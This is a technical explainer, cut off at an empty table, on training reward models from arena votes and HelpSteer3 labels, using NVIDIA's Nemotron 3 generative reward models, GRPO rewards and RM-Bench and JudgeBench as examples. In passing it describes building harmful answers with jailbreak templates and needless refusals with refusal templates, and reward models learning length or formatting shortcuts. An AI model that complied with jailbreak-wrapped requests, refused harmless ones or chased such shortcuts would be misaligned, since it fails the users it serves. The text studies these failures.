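A preference for long, friendly answers would matter less if voters reliably rejected wrong ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, using about 5,200 single-turn votes from an early arena release. They compared the two answers in each vote on 29 properties, counting words to measure length and using GPT-4-Turbo to assess the rest, including friendliness and the number of minor, moderate and severe errors. They recorded which answer did better on each property, then fitted a regression to predict the vote from these comparisons. The regression estimates the chance that an answer wins when it is better on one property and equal on all the others.

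| Advantage | Chance of winning, human voters | Chance of winning, GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer minor errors | 49% | 50% |
| Fewer moderate errors | 52% | 58% |
| Fewer severe errors | 63% | 76% |

Voters responded to severe errors, but moderate ones hardly affected their choices. The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo is somewhat unfair because the same model identified the errors, so any factual mistake it made would count in its favour and against the voters. Human checkers agreed with 85% of the errors it found, and mistakes in the rest would make voters look less sensitive to errors than they are.

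Many people also ask a chatbot questions because they don't know the answer. In the vote that Surge AI criticised, an answer got the area of a 9-inch cake pan wrong, an error that a visitor who doesn't know the area can't easily spot.

Voters also clearly disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits. A reward model trained on such votes could learn to score a confident guess above an honest "I don't know". In the 388 prompts where voters had taken a position, Li and colleagues found that they favoured answers that supported it. Liu found no significant effect for a sycophancy score in the 140k release, but that score was a simple text measure applied to all prompts.

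In July 2026, Arena published a much larger fact-check. It extracted more than 2 million claims from answers in its text and search arenas, and search agents estimated the probability that each was true. Text arena answers contained about five checkable claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. Across models, factuality had only a weak positive correlation with popularity.

This is weaker evidence about individual voters than the regression by Li and colleagues. A model can avoid false claims by saying very little, which voters reasonably dislike, and a voter may notice a small error but still find the answer more useful. But it does show that a model's popularity among voters is a poor indicator of how often its claims are true.

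### Bias or better answers?

A longer answer may win because it covers something the shorter one left out, and one with headings may win because it helps visitors find what they need. LMSYS notes, for example, that explaining the steps can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Arena now says that rewarding style is "not an incorrect thing to do" and that its main concern is style that hides errors.

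Style control can't separate a preference for length from a preference for the useful content in longer answers. The regression's model scores account for some models being both better and wordier than others, but not for a model writing more when a question calls for a longer answer. If the extra paragraphs contain useful advice, the regression still attributes their appeal to length.

Some of the evidence suggests that voters value completeness. In the French data, a difference of one standard deviation in length raised the odds of winning by 45% among shorter answers but by only 6% among longer ones, as expected if extra text mainly helps when an answer is too brief. In *RSI Arena*, one agent's model started with a median answer of 61 tokens, which is often too short to cover everything. When its median rose to 508 in a later round, its deficit to NVIDIA's own chat model shrank from 207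 points to 35, even with style control. Another agent's model went from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed near the top, so voters were not simply rewarding length.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the arena rankings with seven capability benchmarks that ignore presentation. If formatting were mainly a distraction, controlling for it should bring the rankings closer to the benchmark results. Instead, it lowered the correlation slightly on all seven. On the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and to 0.635 when they also controlled for length and language. The differences from controlling for formatting alone were all within the margin of error, so the test doesn't show that the raw ranking is better, but it also doesn't support the idea that the corrected ranking measures ability more accurately.

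An experiment could measure how much style itself affects votes. Researchers would remove the heading and bold formatting from a copy of an answer, then randomly show visitors either the original or the copy against the same competing answer. Because the words are identical, any difference in win rate would come from the formatting. In 2024, LMSYS announced plans for randomised trials of length and formatting.

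Length is harder to test this way because extra words usually add content. Researchers can pad an answer with repetition, but this measures only how people react to padding. Tone is somewhere in between, because a language model can rewrite a neutral answer in a cheerful voice, but someone has to check that the rewrite kept the facts and caveats.

In a small test, Li and colleagues instructed four models to write answers with either the three properties that judges liked most or the three they liked least. For 80 prompts, two of the researchers then compared these answers with reference answers. The popular properties raised the win rate by at most 3.75 percentage points, or three prompts, while the unpopular ones lowered it by 2.5 to 20 points. The instructions changed content as well as style, because the properties included avoiding severe errors and meeting the user's requirements.

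Even a perfect experiment would show only that formatting wins votes, and visitors may be right to like it. Researchers would also have to test whether formatting helps readers, for example by asking them to find a particular fact in each version. If the formatted version won more votes but readers did no better at the task, the case for calling the preference a bias would be stronger.

### What a builder can do with the labels

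A builder who wants to reduce these effects can change the labels or how training uses them. The 140k release already includes the counts needed to do this.

**Balancing or filtering by length.** The simplest method is to make longer and shorter answers win equally often. If the longer answer won 720 of 1,000 votes, as in the first round of *RSI Arena*, a builder would keep all 280 votes for the shorter answer and a random 280 of the 720 for the longer one. This discards 44% of the data. If 11,000 to 12,000 votes remained after a licence check, about 6,400 would be left after balancing. Giving each vote for the longer answer a weight of 0.39 achieves the same balance without discarding any votes.

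Keeping only pairs of similar length discards even more data. At most 220 of the 999 votes in *RSI Arena* had answers within a factor of 1.2 of each other in length, and the longer answer still won 57% of those votes. Either method also removes some of the reward for completeness. After balancing, votes in which the longer answer was rambling or wrong make up a larger share of the data than they did on the site. Huang and colleagues did not train a reward model on balanced votes, so they measured the loss of data but not the effect on the finished model.

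**Removing a fitted style effect.** A builder can also apply style control during training. On the leaderboard, each model has a single score, which can't vary with the length of a particular answer. A reward model reads the answer and can learn to reward length directly, so fitting it together with the style coefficients would not reliably separate the two. It is safer to estimate the coefficients first and keep them fixed. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, the loss for a winning answer $w$ and a losing answer $l$ becomes

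$$-\log \sigma\Big(r_w - r_l + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big),$$

where $z_k$ is the winner's style minus the loser's. The builder leaves out the style terms when the finished model scores new answers.

For the two packing lists, the style terms alone predict a 58% chance that A wins. If the reward model starts by giving both answers the same score, a vote for A changes the scores in proportion to 0.42 and a vote for B in proportion to 0.58. Without the style terms, both figures would be 0.5. A generative reward model writes its scores as text, so the builder can't just add a style term to them. One option is to weight each vote by 0.86 if A won and 1.19 if B won, which cancels the advantage that style alone would give A.

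The effect of style depends on the task, so a single set of coefficients corrects for it only roughly. Miroyan and colleagues found a length coefficient of 0.334 overall but 0.156 for factual look-ups. In the French data, bold text raised the odds of winning by 39% on requests for advice but had no clear effect on translations. A builder could use the category tags in the release to estimate separate coefficients.

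LMSYS and Zilinskas and colleagues both measured changes in rankings, and the comparison with capability benchmarks gives little reason to expect a more accurate reward model. Khorasani and colleagues made several changes to DPO, including a length correction, so their results don't show the effect of the correction alone.

**Adding verified or expert labels.** Arena has combined votes with fact-checking in an optional version of its leaderboard. For each pair, it calculates the average probability that the claims in each answer are true, $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$, and turns the difference into a factuality label between 0 and 1:

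$$y_{\text{fact}} = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar p_A - \bar p_B}{\tau}\right)$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly a given difference counts. By default, the ranking weights factuality at 25% and votes at 75%. As the weight on factuality rises, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models mostly gain or hold steady, while Claude and Gemini models hold steady or fall.

A builder could use the same formula for training labels, but a weight of 25% would not reverse any single vote. Suppose a visitor voted for A, whose claims have an average probability of 0.80, over B, whose claims average 0.95. With $\tau$ at 0.15, the factuality label is 0.27, and the combined label is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.27, or about 0.82, which still clearly favours A. On a leaderboard, such small shifts add up over thousands of votes. The builder would need to give factuality a weight of about 70%, or drop votes for answers with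 a clear factual error, to train a reward model to score the more accurate answer higher in such a pair. Fact-checking also can't help in the 24% of text battles where neither answer made a checkable claim.

Expert labels cover more kinds of question. In *Search Arena*, three experts agreed with the visitors' choices in 68% of a sample of 100 votes, excluding ties, so expert labels would often differ from the votes. Adding HelpSteer3's labels should make a reward model more careful about facts, because the annotation guidelines put correctness first. It probably won't remove a preference for longer answers, which the annotators shared. NVIDIA's results don't show how much HelpSteer3 or the arena votes contributed.

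## Training the reward model on the labels

Training a reward model on labelled pairs requires choosing a starting model, converting each label into target scores, and deciding how much to penalise judgements that differ from those targets. For the Nemotron 3 series, NVIDIA has published the starting models and the reward formula, but only part of the method for converting labels.

### Choosing the initial model

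When Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained generative reward models on HelpSteer3, the chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did much worse than a smaller reasoning model derived from it. The gap varied by task. On the logical reasoning pairs in JudgeBench, the reasoning model chose correctly 73.5% of the time and the chat model 45.9%. On coding pairs, the figures were 76.2% and 45.2%. But on the safety pairs in another benchmark, RM-Bench, the two were nearly level, at 90.6% and 91.4%. A judge can often recognise a harmful answer or a needless refusal by reading it, but it has to work through a program to find the bug.

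The initial model is especially important because GRPO can only strengthen reasoning that the model already produces some of the time. If the model doesn't check the arithmetic in an answer in any of its sampled judgements, GRPO can't reinforce that check.

NVIDIA next used Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, for both Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters. Generating a token therefore takes less than half as much arithmetic as in the 49-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues used, but the model needs far more memory because all its parameters have to be available.

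NVIDIA trained the reward model for Nemotron 3 Ultra starting from Ultra after supervised training, a model with 550 billion parameters that uses 55 billion per token. The reward model is therefore similar in ability to the policy, but the two also share their early training and probably some factual errors. If both learned the wrong date for a treaty, the reward model won't penalise the policy for repeating it. A general preference for Ultra's own style would do less harm, because during RLHF the reward model compares answers from the same policy, and a bonus that every answer receives doesn't change which ones score above average.

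Developers without a reasoning model can first teach a chat model to reason. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model for stories that was trained at Alibaba. The team started from Qwen2.5 chat models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and trained them to imitate written analyses before using reinforcement learning.

### Targets from HelpSteer3

For each pair of responses, NVIDIA's reward model predicts two helpfulness scores and a ranking score, and the training targets for all three come from HelpSteer3's annotators. Their helpfulness scores already use the model's scale, and their comparison labels from −3 to 3 are converted, in order, to ranking scores from 1 to 6. Wang and colleagues don't state this conversion, but the six options are worded the same on both scales.

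The conversion removes the gap in the middle of the annotators' scale. The labels −1 and 1 are two points apart, but they become ranking scores of 3 and 4, which are only one point apart. A reward model therefore loses no more on its ranking score for picking the wrong winner in a close pair than for picking the right winner and overstating the preference by one step.

Wang and colleagues explain how they averaged and rounded the preferences of the three annotators they kept, but not how they combined the helpfulness scores. Anyone training on those scores therefore has to decide whether to round the average. Suppose three annotators gave an answer 3, 4 and 4. Rounding the average to 4 makes a prediction of 4 exactly right and a prediction of 3 off by one point. Keeping the average of 3.67 makes the errors 0.33 and 0.67, so the better prediction gains only a third of a point. Unrounded targets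 thus reduce the incentive to match a score that the annotators disagreed about.

A Bradley-Terry model needs less information from each label because it only has to learn which answer won. Wang and colleagues trained theirs with a scaled version of the usual loss, which multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference. A pair labeled 3 therefore counts three times as much as a pair labeled 1.

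### Targets from arena votes

A Bradley-Terry model can train directly on arena votes that have a winner. But a generative reward model like NVIDIA's needs three numbers, and a vote doesn't determine any of them exactly.

| Vote | What it implies about helpfulness | What it implies about the ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| A | A's score is probably at least as high as B's | 1, 2 or 3 |
| B | B's score is probably at least as high as A's | 4, 5 or 6 |
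| Tie | The scores are probably close | None of the six options fits |
| Both bad | Both scores are probably low | Nothing |

A builder could easily give every vote for A the same targets, such as helpfulness scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking score of 2, but these targets would often be wrong. If a visitor chose between two excellent answers and the reward model scores them 5 and 4, its scores are probably more accurate than the targets, yet it still receives a lower reward. After enough such votes, the model would learn to score most arena pairs as one good answer and one poor one.

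Another possibility is to use the votes only for the ranking score and count 1, 2 and 3 as equally correct when A wins. This invents no information, but it leaves the helpfulness scores untrained on arena conversations. That matters for NVIDIA, which relies mainly on the helpfulness scores when it trains a policy.

A builder could also have a strong language model score both answers and keep the scores only where they agree with the vote. The targets would vary with the quality of the answers, but they would also reflect that model's biases, and its provider's terms of use would apply to labels that originally came from people.

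Ties and "both bad" votes could be used to train only the helpfulness scores. HelpSteer3's guidelines offer a precedent for using "both bad" votes this way, since annotators could reject both answers only if they had given each a 1 or a 2. But Wang and colleagues removed those samples, and arena visitors may have a quite different standard for "bad".

*Nemotron 3 Nano* gives the ranges of the scores in its training data, 1 to 5 and 1 to 6, so NVIDIA must have converted the votes to these scales. The paper doesn't give the conversion rule or explain how NVIDIA handled ties and "both bad" votes. A developer may be able to infer some of this from the preference data that NVIDIA released separately as Nemotron-RLHF-GenRM-v1.

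### Synthetic safety pairs

HelpSteer3's annotators skipped requests for unsafe content, so NVIDIA made its own preference pairs to teach the reward model to judge refusals. NVIDIA took prompts from the datasets it had already used for the policy's supervised safety training and produced a good and a bad answer to each.

For a harmful prompt, the good answer is a safe one and the bad answer complies. To get bad answers, NVIDIA wrapped some prompts in jailbreak templates, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safety training. It also sent prompts to models directly and used a moderation classifier to find the harmful responses.

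For a harmless prompt, the good answer is an ordinary reply that the classifier labels safe. The bad answer is a needless refusal, which NVIDIA generated using templates that instruct a model to refuse. If someone asks how to kill a Python process, for example, the reward model should rate an answer that gives the command higher than a lecture about violence.

The pairs need both harmful and harmless prompts. If all the prompts were harmful, the reward model could get every pair right by choosing the refusal regardless of the prompt. It would then reward a policy that refused too often.

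NVIDIA generated answers with five open models, filtered them, and picked one good and one bad answer at random for each prompt. Using several models makes it harder for the reward model to associate safety with one model's style. It could still learn other shortcuts, because jailbreak and refusal templates may leave recognisable traces in the text. The pairs also contrast clear compliance with clear refusal, so the reward model probably learns little from them about difficult cases in between, such as a reply that explains in general terms how a poison works but leaves out the dose.

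The way NVIDIA made the answers determines which one is better, so no person compares them. Like an arena vote, each pair comes with a winner but no helpfulness scores, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* doesn't explain how NVIDIA assigned the scores.

### Training on both orders

NVIDIA includes every pair twice, once in each order. If the original targets are $(h_1, h_2, g)$, the swapped pair's targets are $(h_2, h_1, 7-g)$. Each position then holds the preferred answer equally often across the dataset, so a model can't gain by favouring either position. This also cancels the slight bias towards the first answer in HelpSteer3's code labels.

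Balanced data doesn't guarantee consistent judgements. The two orders are separate training examples, and NVIDIA's reward has no term for giving the same verdict on both. With a reward based only on whether the model picks the right winner, GRPO could fail to correct a strong position bias. If the model always chose the first answer, all its judgements would be right in one order and wrong in the other. Every judgement in a group would earn the same reward, so all the advantages would be zero.

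Graded scores help when the model wrongly prefers the first answer in every judgement. If the targets are 2, 4 and 5, a judgement of 4, 2 and 2 has a total error of 7, while a judgement of 4, 3 and 3 has a total error of 5. GRPO reinforces the judgement with the smaller error, which moves the model towards the right verdict.

### The reward and a worked example

*Nemotron 3 Nano* gives this reward for a single judgement:

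$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |P_{h1} - G_{h1}| - |P_{h2} - G_{h2}| - |P_r - G_r|$$

Here $P$ stands for the model's predictions and $G$ for the targets, while $h1$ and $h2$ are the two helpfulness scores and $r$ is the ranking. $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. The best possible reward is 0.

The formula treats some very different mistakes as equal. With the toast targets of 4, 2 and 2, consider three judgements:

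- Scores of 3 and 3 with a ranking of 3 have errors of 1, 1 and 1. The judgement is too cautious but names the right winner.
- Scores of 4 and 2 with a ranking of 5 have errors of 0, 0 and 3. The ranking names the wrong winner and contradicts the scores.
- Scores of 3 and 4 with a ranking of 2 have errors of 1, 2 and 0. This time the ranking is right and the helpfulness scores favour the wrong toast.

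All three earn −3. How much each matters depends on how the builder uses the scores. NVIDIA uses the ranking score in policy training only when the helpfulness scores are equal, so the contradictory ranking of 5 would do no harm, but the helpfulness scores of 3 and 4 would reward the policy for the worse toast. If a builder used only the ranking score, the ranking of 5 would reward the worse toast and the helpfulness scores would have no effect.

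NVIDIA samples eight judgements per pair. The table shows a possible group for the toasts and the advantages GRPO would calculate, assuming that an output in the wrong format receives only the format penalty. That penalty is 10 points for Nano, down from 100 in Wang and colleagues' original recipe.

| Helpfulness scores | Ranking | Reward | Advantage with a penalty of 10 | Advantage with a penalty of 100 |
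|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.06 | 0.45 |
| 4, 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 4, 3 | 2 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 4, 3 | 3 | −2 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 3, 3 | 3 | −3 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 4, 2 | 5 | −3 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 3, 4 | 5 | −6 | −0.90 | 0.26 |
| Wrong format | – | −10 or −100 | −2.20 | −2.64 |

With the smaller penalty, the mean reward is −3.25 and the standard deviation is 3.07. The judgement with the ranking of 5 has a reward slightly above the mean, so the update reinforces it a little, even though it ranks the wrong toast first. This happens because the badly formatted output pulls the mean down. Without that output, the judgement's advantage, computed over the other seven judgements, would be −0.39.

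With a penalty of 100, one bad output dominates the group's mean and standard deviation. The other outputs' advantages all lie between 0.26 and 0.45, so GRPO reinforces a judgement that is wrong about everything more than half as strongly as the perfect one. *Nemotron 3 Nano* doesn't explain the change to 10, but this effect would be a good reason for it.

A minor drawback of the smaller penalty is that an output with no usable scores can receive a higher reward than a correctly formatted but very inaccurate judgement. Such a judgement can have a total error of up to 13, for example if the targets are 5, 1 and 1 and the model predicts 1, 5 and 6. Errors that large should be rare with a capable starting model.

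Scoring by absolute error also encourages the model to give decisive rankings. Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to a target ranking of 2 and a 40% probability to 5. Predicting 2 gives an expected error of 1.2 points, while predicting 3 gives 1.4. The median of the likely targets minimises the expected absolute error, whereas squared error would favour a score near the mean, in this case 3. Many HelpSteer3 labels lie near −2 and 2, so the model has an incentive to choose 2 or 5 even when it is unsure which response is better. A ranking of 2 is therefore not good evidence of confidence, although averaging several judgements of the same pair can reveal some of the model's uncertainty if the judgements differ.

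A builder could make the reward depend more on identifying the winner by subtracting, say, two extra points whenever the helpfulness scores or the ranking put the wrong answer ahead. In the example above, the cautious judgement would still receive −3 and the other two would receive −5.

### Batches and updates

NVIDIA trained Nano's reward model on batches of 128 prompts with eight judgements each, making one update from all 1,024 judgements. Wang and colleagues sampled 512 judgements at a time, from 64 prompts, and split them into two batches of 256. Their model had therefore changed slightly between writing the judgements and the second update, a mismatch that Nano's single update avoids. At Nano's batch size, one pass over HelpSteer3 with each pair of responses in both orders would take at most about 630 updates, and the arena votes and safety pairs would add more.

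Wang and colleagues trained on 95% of the data and kept 5% for validation, with up to 8,192 tokens per example. They used a penalty with a weight of 0.001 to limit how far the model moved from its starting point. They tried two learning rates and saved the model every five rounds of sampling so they could choose the best version.

The generative models trained for two epochs, or four when the dataset was small. The Bradley-Terry models trained for only one, because such models tend to overfit after that. A Bradley-Terry model is trained on the same two answers and the same label in every epoch and can start to memorise them. Memorising is probably less of a problem for a generative model because it writes new judgements each time, though the labels still repeat.

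### Rewarding only the winner

Many preference datasets record only which answer won, so other groups use a simpler reward. RM-R1 gets a reward when it picks the preferred answer and a penalty when it picks the other. Li and colleagues do the same with stories, giving +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Arena votes and safety pairs would fit this design without anyone having to invent scores for them.

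With a right-or-wrong reward, a model that guesses will be right half the time, and GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. NVIDIA's three scores have 150 possible combinations, so a guess seldom matches all three. A right-or-wrong reward also trains the model less once it becomes good at a pair. If each of eight judgements has a 90% chance of being right, all eight will be right 43% of the time, and the group will then have no effect on the model because every judgement gets the same reward. NVIDIA's reward can still differ between judgements that pick the same winner.

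Li and colleagues tried to make each verdict more useful for training by weighting it according to the model's certainty. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the output, which is high when the model spreads probability across many possible next words. They counted an output as uncertain if its entropy was above the batch median.

| Verdict | Model was certain | Model was uncertain |
|---|---|---|
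| Right | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1 |

The weights concentrate training on confident mistakes and on correct verdicts that the model hasn't yet mastered, and Li and colleagues report that this made training more stable. But their formula can also make the model less sure of correct judgements, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. If all eight verdicts are right and half of them are confident, the average is 1, so the confident verdicts have an advantage of −0.5 and the uncertain ones have +0.5. Without the weights, the model would have learned nothing from this group.

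DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles for each prompt, while the HelpSteer3 team used fixed scoring guidelines. The fixed guidelines match what the annotators read, which should make the annotators' scores easier to predict. Prompt-specific principles can cover things that general guidelines leave out, such as what makes a good wedding toast.

### Teaching the reasoning directly

Developers can also train a reward model to imitate written reasoning. Finding enough of it is difficult, and the published methods take it from three sources.

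*RRC* treats the HelpSteer3 annotators' written justifications and comments as the reasoning, and trains Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to reproduce that text and then the preference. This takes far less compute than GRPO because one pass through the data in batches of 256 is only about 160 updates, and the model doesn't have to generate anything during training.

The drawback is that annotators wrote down their conclusions but not how they reached them. The justifications average 215 characters, or around 35 words. An annotator may have spent ten minutes searching the web and then written only that the second answer gets the date wrong. A model that imitates this sentence learns to say that a date is wrong, but not how to check it. The justifications may still help a small model by showing it what people look for. Testing whether they lead to better judgement than GRPO does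 would require training the same starting model with each method on the same labels.

The reasons behind preference labels can come from a stronger model. Li and colleagues had more than 4,000 pairs of stories with preferences from professional screenwriters, but no reasons for them. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to analyse each pair in both orders and kept the analysis only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. About 1,400 pairs, roughly a third, passed. They first trained the reward model to imitate those analyses, then used the pairs that had failed the filter for reinforcement learning, since these still had reliable human labels. They also added synthetic pairs on which several strong models agreed in both orders.

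Filtering removes analyses that lead to the wrong verdict or depend on the order of the stories. It also selects the pairs on which Gemini already agreed with the screenwriters, so the model learns little during the imitation stage about where the screenwriters' taste differs from Gemini's. It has to learn those cases during the later reinforcement learning, but the synthetic pairs again reflect what the strong models agree on. ReasonGRM, another generative reward model, also filters its reasoning before training on it.

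**From a helper model that knows the answer.** In GRAM-R², from Wang and colleagues at Northeastern University in China, the helper model writes several explanations of each given preference, and a formula picks one:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{\log p(\text{explanation} \mid \text{pair, label})}{\log p(\text{explanation})}$$

Suppose the helper assigns two explanations the same log-probability, −40, when given the pair and the label. One is specific and has a log-probability of −100 on its own, so it scores −0.4. The other is a stock phrase that could follow almost any pair. Its log-probability on its own is −50, so it scores −0.8 and ranks below the specific one.

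After training on these explanations, the reward model itself labels new pairs in three rounds of 500,000. The helper explains each label before the reward model trains on the enlarged set. To limit the spread of errors, the team takes a majority vote over several predictions and drops pairs on which the model's confidence is too low.

This method needs very little human writing, but the helper model knows the verdict before it writes its reasoning. If a label is wrong, the model will still make the best case it can for the wrong answer. In the Alibaba method, Gemini had to reach the screenwriter's choice without seeing it, which is better evidence that the reasoning supports the verdict. Majority voting can't fix a bias that all the predictions share, and training on the results may strengthen it. Even so, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, GRAM-R² scored 6.9 points higher on RM-Bench than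 an ordinary generative reward model.

### From general helpfulness to principles

NVIDIA kept much the same reinforcement learning method after Nano and changed what the reward model judges.

| Policy | Starting point of the reward model | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | General helpfulness |
| Nemotron 3 Super | The same Qwen model | Adds principles |
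| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Ultra after supervised training | Principles if the user supplies them, otherwise general helpfulness |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | A variant of Ultra's reward model | Average over separate criteria |

A reward model that follows principles lets a developer ask for something that annotators and voters didn't reward, such as fewer headings. NVIDIA's researchers had prepared for this by turning HelpSteer3's comments into short yes-or-no criteria. NVIDIA used principles to guide how Super describes its identity and handles safety questions, which are matters of company policy more than public taste.

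When given several principles, Ultra's reward model writes two helpfulness scores and a ranking for each principle, then gives an overall judgement. The policy's reward uses only the overall scores. NVIDIA trained the policy's chat skills in several rounds, looked for weaknesses after each, and prepared new data to address them. If answers started switching between languages, for example, a developer could add a principle about staying in the user's language and keep using the same reward model.

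NVIDIA's technical reports don't explain where the targets for individual principles come from. The ordinary HelpSteer3 labels measure overall helpfulness, so they can't show whether the model applied a particular principle correctly. For example, an annotator might prefer the longer of two answers overall, even if the shorter one better follows a principle about brevity.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* replaces the overall judgement with the mean of the scores for the separate criteria. This makes the weighting explicit and prevents the model from weighting one criterion above the others. With five criteria, the mean moves in steps of 0.2, so two decent answers are also less likely to tie.

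An equal average can give the wrong result if the criteria overlap. In this version of the toast example, two criteria cover the user's instructions and three cover style:

| Criterion | First toast | Second toast |
|---|---|---|
| Half the length | 5 | 2 |
| No driving joke | 5 | 1 |
| Warm | 3 | 5 |
| Well phrased | 3 | 5 |
| Memorable | 2 | 5 |
| Mean | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The second toast ignores both requests and still ties, because three criteria on the list reward good writing. An overall judgement could have given the instructions more weight. With the average, the developer has to account for that when choosing the criteria.

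NVIDIA also penalized the variant for Nemotron 3.5 for long reasoning, so it learned to reason more briefly. NVIDIA combined this with multi-token prediction, in which a small extra part of the network drafts several tokens for the main model to check at once. Together, the two changes made policy training substantially faster.

The report doesn't give the size of the length penalty. If it were one point per 2,000 tokens, an exact judgement that takes 3,000 tokens would get a reward of −1.5, the same as a judgement that is one point off but takes 1,000 tokens. With any larger penalty, the shorter, less accurate judgement would get the higher reward. On easy pairs, where all eight judgements are exact, they differ only in length, so GRPO always favours the shortest. A builder therefore has to check that the model still reasons at length about pairs that need it, such as two long programs that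 differ in one line.

NVIDIA also added newly collected preference data to the training blend for the chat specialist that it trained with this reward model. NVIDIA doesn't make clear whether it trained the reward model on any of the new data or only used the prompts to train the chat specialist.

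## Testing what the reward model has learned

A reward model can match its training labels closely and still judge badly, for example because it has learned that the longer answer usually wins. Developers also test it on pairs of answers, one known to be correct and the other wrong, and count how often it picks the correct one. NVIDIA's main public tests are RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

### From RewardBench to RM-Bench and JudgeBench

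The first widely used test, *RewardBench* from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has pairs of answers in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. By 2025, Wang and colleagues considered it no longer relevant for the best reward models, which chose correctly in more than 95% of the pairs and were therefore hard to tell apart. A model could also choose correctly in the mathematics pairs without doing any mathematics, because the better answers put the result in a box and the worse ones put it after the heading "# Answer". Some of the hard chat labels came from GPT-4, which gave an advantage to reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

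*RM-Bench* (2024) covers chat, mathematics, code and safety with 1,327 prompts. For the chat prompts, the correct answers come from GPT-4o, and the wrong ones are the same answers with errors inserted, sometimes by changing only one word. People checked both. Since both answers originate from GPT-4o, a reward model can't find the right one by recognising a stronger model's style.

Each answer comes in three versions: concise, verbose, and verbose with headings, bold text or lists. Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "normal" comparisons, both answers have the same style. In the three "easy" ones, the correct answer is longer or better formatted, and in the three "hard" ones, the wrong answer is.

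In a hard case, a user might ask which planet has the shortest day, with a correct one-sentence answer naming Jupiter and a wrong answer naming Saturn in three paragraphs with headings. A reward model that can identify the right planet will choose the short answer, while one that judges only by length and formatting will choose the long one. Across the benchmark, the second model would score 100% on easy cases, about 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. Its average would be 50%, the same as for random guessing, so its bias is visible only when the three levels are scored separately.

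JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, in general knowledge, logical reasoning, mathematics and coding. It doesn't vary the answers' style. With so few pairs, chance can move a score of about 75% by four or five points in either direction.

### Which parts of HelpSteer3 help

Wang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on different parts of HelpSteer3 and on older datasets, always starting from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained generative models on some of the same data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

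| Training data | Bradley-Terry: RM-Bench | Bradley-Terry: JudgeBench | Generative: RM-Bench | Generative: JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All HelpSteer3 subsets | 78.5 | 68.9 | 82.7 | 75.1 |
| English (general, STEM, code) | 79.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual only | 82.4 | 69.4 | 84.2 | 72.3 |
| General only | 77.1 | 69.7 | – | – |
| STEM only | 78.4 | 68.9 | – | – |
| Code only | 73.5 | 72.0 | – | – |
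| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 | 81.7 | 72.0 |

More data did not reliably make a better Bradley-Terry model. The model trained on all the data did worse on both benchmarks than the English model, and worse than the multilingual model, which was trained on a fifth of the data. It barely beat the model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, which has less than a quarter as many samples, and the two differed by a single pair on JudgeBench.

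Among models trained on one subset, the multilingual model did best on RM-Bench and the code model did best on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues report an improvement of more than five points over the best older dataset on both benchmarks, but these gains come from two different models, the multilingual model on RM-Bench and the English model on JudgeBench. The English model alone gained 2.6 points on RM-Bench and 5.1 on JudgeBench.

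The team also left out one English subset at a time. Whichever subset they left out, the RM-Bench score fell by one or two points and the JudgeBench score rose by one or two, which is five to seven pairs. Differences of this size could be noise. Wang and colleagues don't say which test they used to pick the best version of each model. If they used the benchmarks, all the scores are somewhat too high.

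For the generative models, averaging 32 judgements of each pair improved scores more than most changes to the training data did. The model trained on all subsets rose from 82.7% to 84.0% on RM-Bench and from 75.1% to 78.6% on JudgeBench. The multilingual model rose from 84.2% to 85.5% on RM-Bench and from 72.3% to 76.3% on JudgeBench. Most of the gain on JudgeBench came from logical reasoning, where the model trained on all subsets went from 73.5% to 83.7%. Averaging reduces accidental errors that can occur in a single chain of reasoning, but it does little about a bias that all 32 judgements share. On the hard cases of RM-Bench, the model trained on all subsets gained only 1.1 points.

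### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

The models in the two halves of the table had different starting points. The generative models started from the 49-billion-parameter reasoning model, so their lead of 4.2 points on RM-Bench and 6.2 on JudgeBench could come from the method, the starting model or both.

When the team trained both kinds of model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the same data, the generative model scored 72.5% and 53.4%, well below the Bradley-Terry model's 78.5% and 68.9%. So the generative method did not help by itself. The team did not report results for a Bradley-Terry model built on the reasoning model.

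*RRC* found the opposite. The generative version of its 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model ranked answers better on the same two benchmarks. That version learned from people's written reasons, which a chat model may need before it can judge well in writing. Two experiments with models of such different sizes can't settle this.

The starting model probably also explains why the choice of data mattered so little to the generative models. On RM-Bench, the model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference scored within 1.0 point of the one trained on all of HelpSteer3, and on JudgeBench it scored within 3.1 points. Wang and colleagues don't give a score for the reasoning model before this training, so it is unclear how much either dataset added.

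The gain was also uneven across RM-Bench's domains:

| Model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
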